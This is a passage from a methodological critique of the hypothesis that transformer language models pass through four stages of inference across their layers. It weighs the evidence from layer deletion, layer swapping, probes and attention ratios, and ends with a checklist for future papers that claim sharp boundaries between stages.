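The hypothesis specifies which quantities should change, but it doesn't give a layer, a tolerance or a width for any of its three boundaries. It places the transition from feature engineering to prediction "after about the halfway point". This is precise enough to describe broad regions, but it makes no claim about sharpness that a test could refute.

Where the evidence allows an estimate of width, it suggests a gradual change. Prediction neurons become more common from about the midpoint of the model to 85 per cent of its depth. In a 32-layer model that span is about 11 layers, which gives a transition width of about 9 layers if the increase is even. For the feature-engineering stage, Lad and colleagues cite probes for place and time from earlier work by two of their group, Gurnee and Tegmark, and write that the probes' accuracy improves "drastically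 but smoothly". The hypothesis does not meet the two-layer limit on these measures, though its caveats show that it was not intended to.

The most abrupt change in the study is between deleting the first layer and deleting a later one. Lad and colleagues interpret the first layer as an extension of the embedding, partly because Pythia's first MLP runs in parallel with attention and therefore receives only the current token. The sharp edge separates one unusual layer from the others, but it doesn't separate detokenization from feature engineering, since in their account the model mostly joins tokens after that layer.

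The hypothesis also lacks controls for the pattern that motivated it. All 16 models on the study's list are trained, and even identical layers could produce more damage at the two ends than in the middle. Suppose that each layer of a 32-layer model adds an update of equal length, at right angles to the others, and repairs 5 per cent of any disturbance it receives. Ignoring the embedding, the relative disturbance that reaches the output after deleting layer l is

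(1/√l) × 0.95^(32 − l)

This is 0.20 for layer 1, 0.10 for layer 10 and 0.18 for layer 32. Early deletions do more damage because the stream is still short, and late deletions do more because few layers remain to repair the damage. The example can't explain why deleting the first layer is catastrophic, since the damage there is only twice the minimum. But it shows that a model being more sensitive to deletions at the ends than in the middle is weak evidence for different stages.

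*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) gives another explanation of robustness that doesn't depend on the four stages. It tracks a few collective properties of each model's representations from layer to layer. In eight trained models, these properties entered a "working phase" and stayed there through the deep layers. In untrained models, they tended to drift towards collapse or noise. The paper argues that removing or reordering layers does little harm because trained models remain in the working phase. The deletion experiments need untrained controls like these, but here the controls support a difference between trained and untrained models, not between one stage and the next.

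The hypothesis does much better on the variety of tools used to test it. Neuron counts come from the weights, attention locality from the attention patterns, probe accuracy from the activations and deletion damage from an intervention, so a single outlier token or dimension could not easily produce them all. However, Lad and colleagues mostly use different tools to characterise different stages, rather than several tools to locate the same boundary. Several measures do change near the middle of the network. The logit lens result, which is flat in the early layers, is the least reliable of these, because Belrose and colleagues found smooth progress with the tuned lens. Both lenses did start flat, though, on the multiple-choice questions that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used.

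Deleting or swapping layers measures how much damage the edit does, but not whether the layers do different kinds of work. Lad and colleagues came closer to testing this when they analysed swaps in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, comparing a moved layer's output with its usual output and with that of the layer it replaced. In the feature-engineering region, the output of an MLP moved one place earlier was more like that of the layer it replaced than like its own usual output. In the second half of the model, MLPs kept their usual output, which was nearly at right angles to that of their neighbours. This suggests a change from interchangeable layers to specialised ones.

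It is the study's best evidence for a boundary near the middle, but it comes from only two models. The change was smoother in GPT-2 XL than in Pythia, and the attention outputs became more alike in GPT-2 XL but less alike in Pythia.

Lad and colleagues also repeated blocks of five layers. Repeating a block in the second half lowered the entropy of the prediction, while repeating an earlier one had less effect. Repeating layers at 80 to 90 per cent of depth improved benchmark scores. These results support the idea that late layers sharpen the prediction, but repeating five layers at a time can't show to within two layers where the sharpening starts.

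The hypothesis holds up well across models of 12 to 48 layers from five families. But the study lists only one trained version of each model, so it can't separate differences between training runs from differences between designs.

### The dispute over attention and MLPs

The first version of the hypothesis used a shift from attention-heavy to MLP-heavy computation to mark the start of prediction ensembling. Csordás and colleagues object that attention's contribution falls only slightly relative to the MLPs' contribution, and that this change is "gradual and not dramatic". They also question the evidence from attention locality. A drop in later layers' attention to the previous five tokens doesn't show that these layers have finished gathering context, because they may be gathering it from further away or from more tokens. Finally, they note that Lad and colleagues didn't study how harder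 inputs or greater model depth affect the stages.

The best reply comes from the critics' own measurements. In Llama 3.1 70B, about ten times the size of the largest model Lad and colleagues tested, the layers' contributions dropped sharply near the middle, and attention's dropped the most. Skipping layers had a different kind of effect on each side of that point. A division between gathering context and forming a prediction may therefore be clearer in large models than the original study could show. The evidence for the stages also never depended on the attention ratio alone, since prediction neurons and the swapping analysis point to the same region.

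This reply supports dividing the layers into stages, but it doesn't justify the phrase "phase transition" for the smaller models. In some of them, the attention ratio doesn't even fall through every layer, because attention's share rises again in GPT-2's final layer. The drop in Llama 3.1 70B is sharp, but its width hasn't been estimated, so it can't establish a sharp boundary either.

Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the vectors of Qwen2.5 14B from those of the shallower Qwen2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers. If the transition between stages also widens with depth, it will fit within a two-layer limit only in shallow models.

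### What later writers assumed

Some later writers treat the hypothesis as if it had passed tests that its authors never ran. Blayney and colleagues cite it for layer behaviours that change sharply with depth. Kowshik and Loftus write that the study "revealed four universal stages" and omit the caveat about fuzzy boundaries. They also describe five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, although most of the models in the study were much smaller.

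Other papers are more careful. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) treats the first stage as a hypothesis and shows that some aspects of it are visible in the weights without running the model. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) adds interventions, which place detokenization mainly in the early layers of every architecture tested. It then predicts that early layers should already indicate whether the model will succeed in joining a split word, and a linear probe confirms this for words in isolation and in sentences. The probe compared only the most and least successful fifths of the words to sharpen the contrast, so its result supports the location of the stage but provides little evidence of how abruptly it ends.

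### The value of a descriptive division

A division into stages can be useful even if every boundary is gradual, as long as layers in different regions behave differently on average and the regions come in roughly the same order across models. *Is One Layer Enough?* uses the four stages this way for models that make predictions from tables. It adapts the second stage to include the labels in the table, and it identifies a calibration stage because the prediction's entropy keeps changing after performance levels off.

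Blayney and colleagues found the division into stages useful for understanding ordinary models that other researchers had converted into looped ones. The first layers handled the first stage, the last layers handled the last stage, and the repeated block cycled through the stages in between. They also found limits to this description. The looped model Huginn-0125 didn't match the pattern of any known standard model, and the Parcae models had different stages from those in earlier studies of language models, perhaps because of newer architectural features.

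A fair test of the description would therefore check its predictions rather than require narrow transitions. A researcher could state in advance which signatures should dominate at 5, 35, 70 and 98 per cent of depth, then check them in a model family not used to form the hypothesis. It would count against the description if prediction neurons were as common in the early layers as in the late ones, or if suppression peaked before prediction. A nine-layer transition would not count against it, and a successful test would not be evidence that the stages switch within a single layer.

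### A checklist for the next paper

1. Does the claim state the quantity, the layer and its tolerance, the width, the size of the change, and the tokens and models that it covers?
2. Did the researchers choose the measure and the limits before they saw the profile?
3. Did they measure every layer near the boundary and examine single prompts as well as the average?
4. Does a continuous score show the change, and does the whole interval for its width lie below the limit?
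5. Could the search have returned no boundary, and how often does it find one in untrained models and random-walk surrogates?
6. Does the change remain without the first token and other dominant tokens, and does a tool with different weaknesses find it at the same layer?
7. Does an intervention have a different kind of effect on each side, beyond what the architecture guarantees?
8. Does the confidence interval cover different training runs, or only different prompts in one model?
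9. Do the tested sizes and families justify words such as "universal"?
10. Which tests did the researchers leave out, and which gave no boundary or a different layer?
11. If the paper relies on a boundary from earlier work, did that work measure its sharpness or only describe regions of the model?
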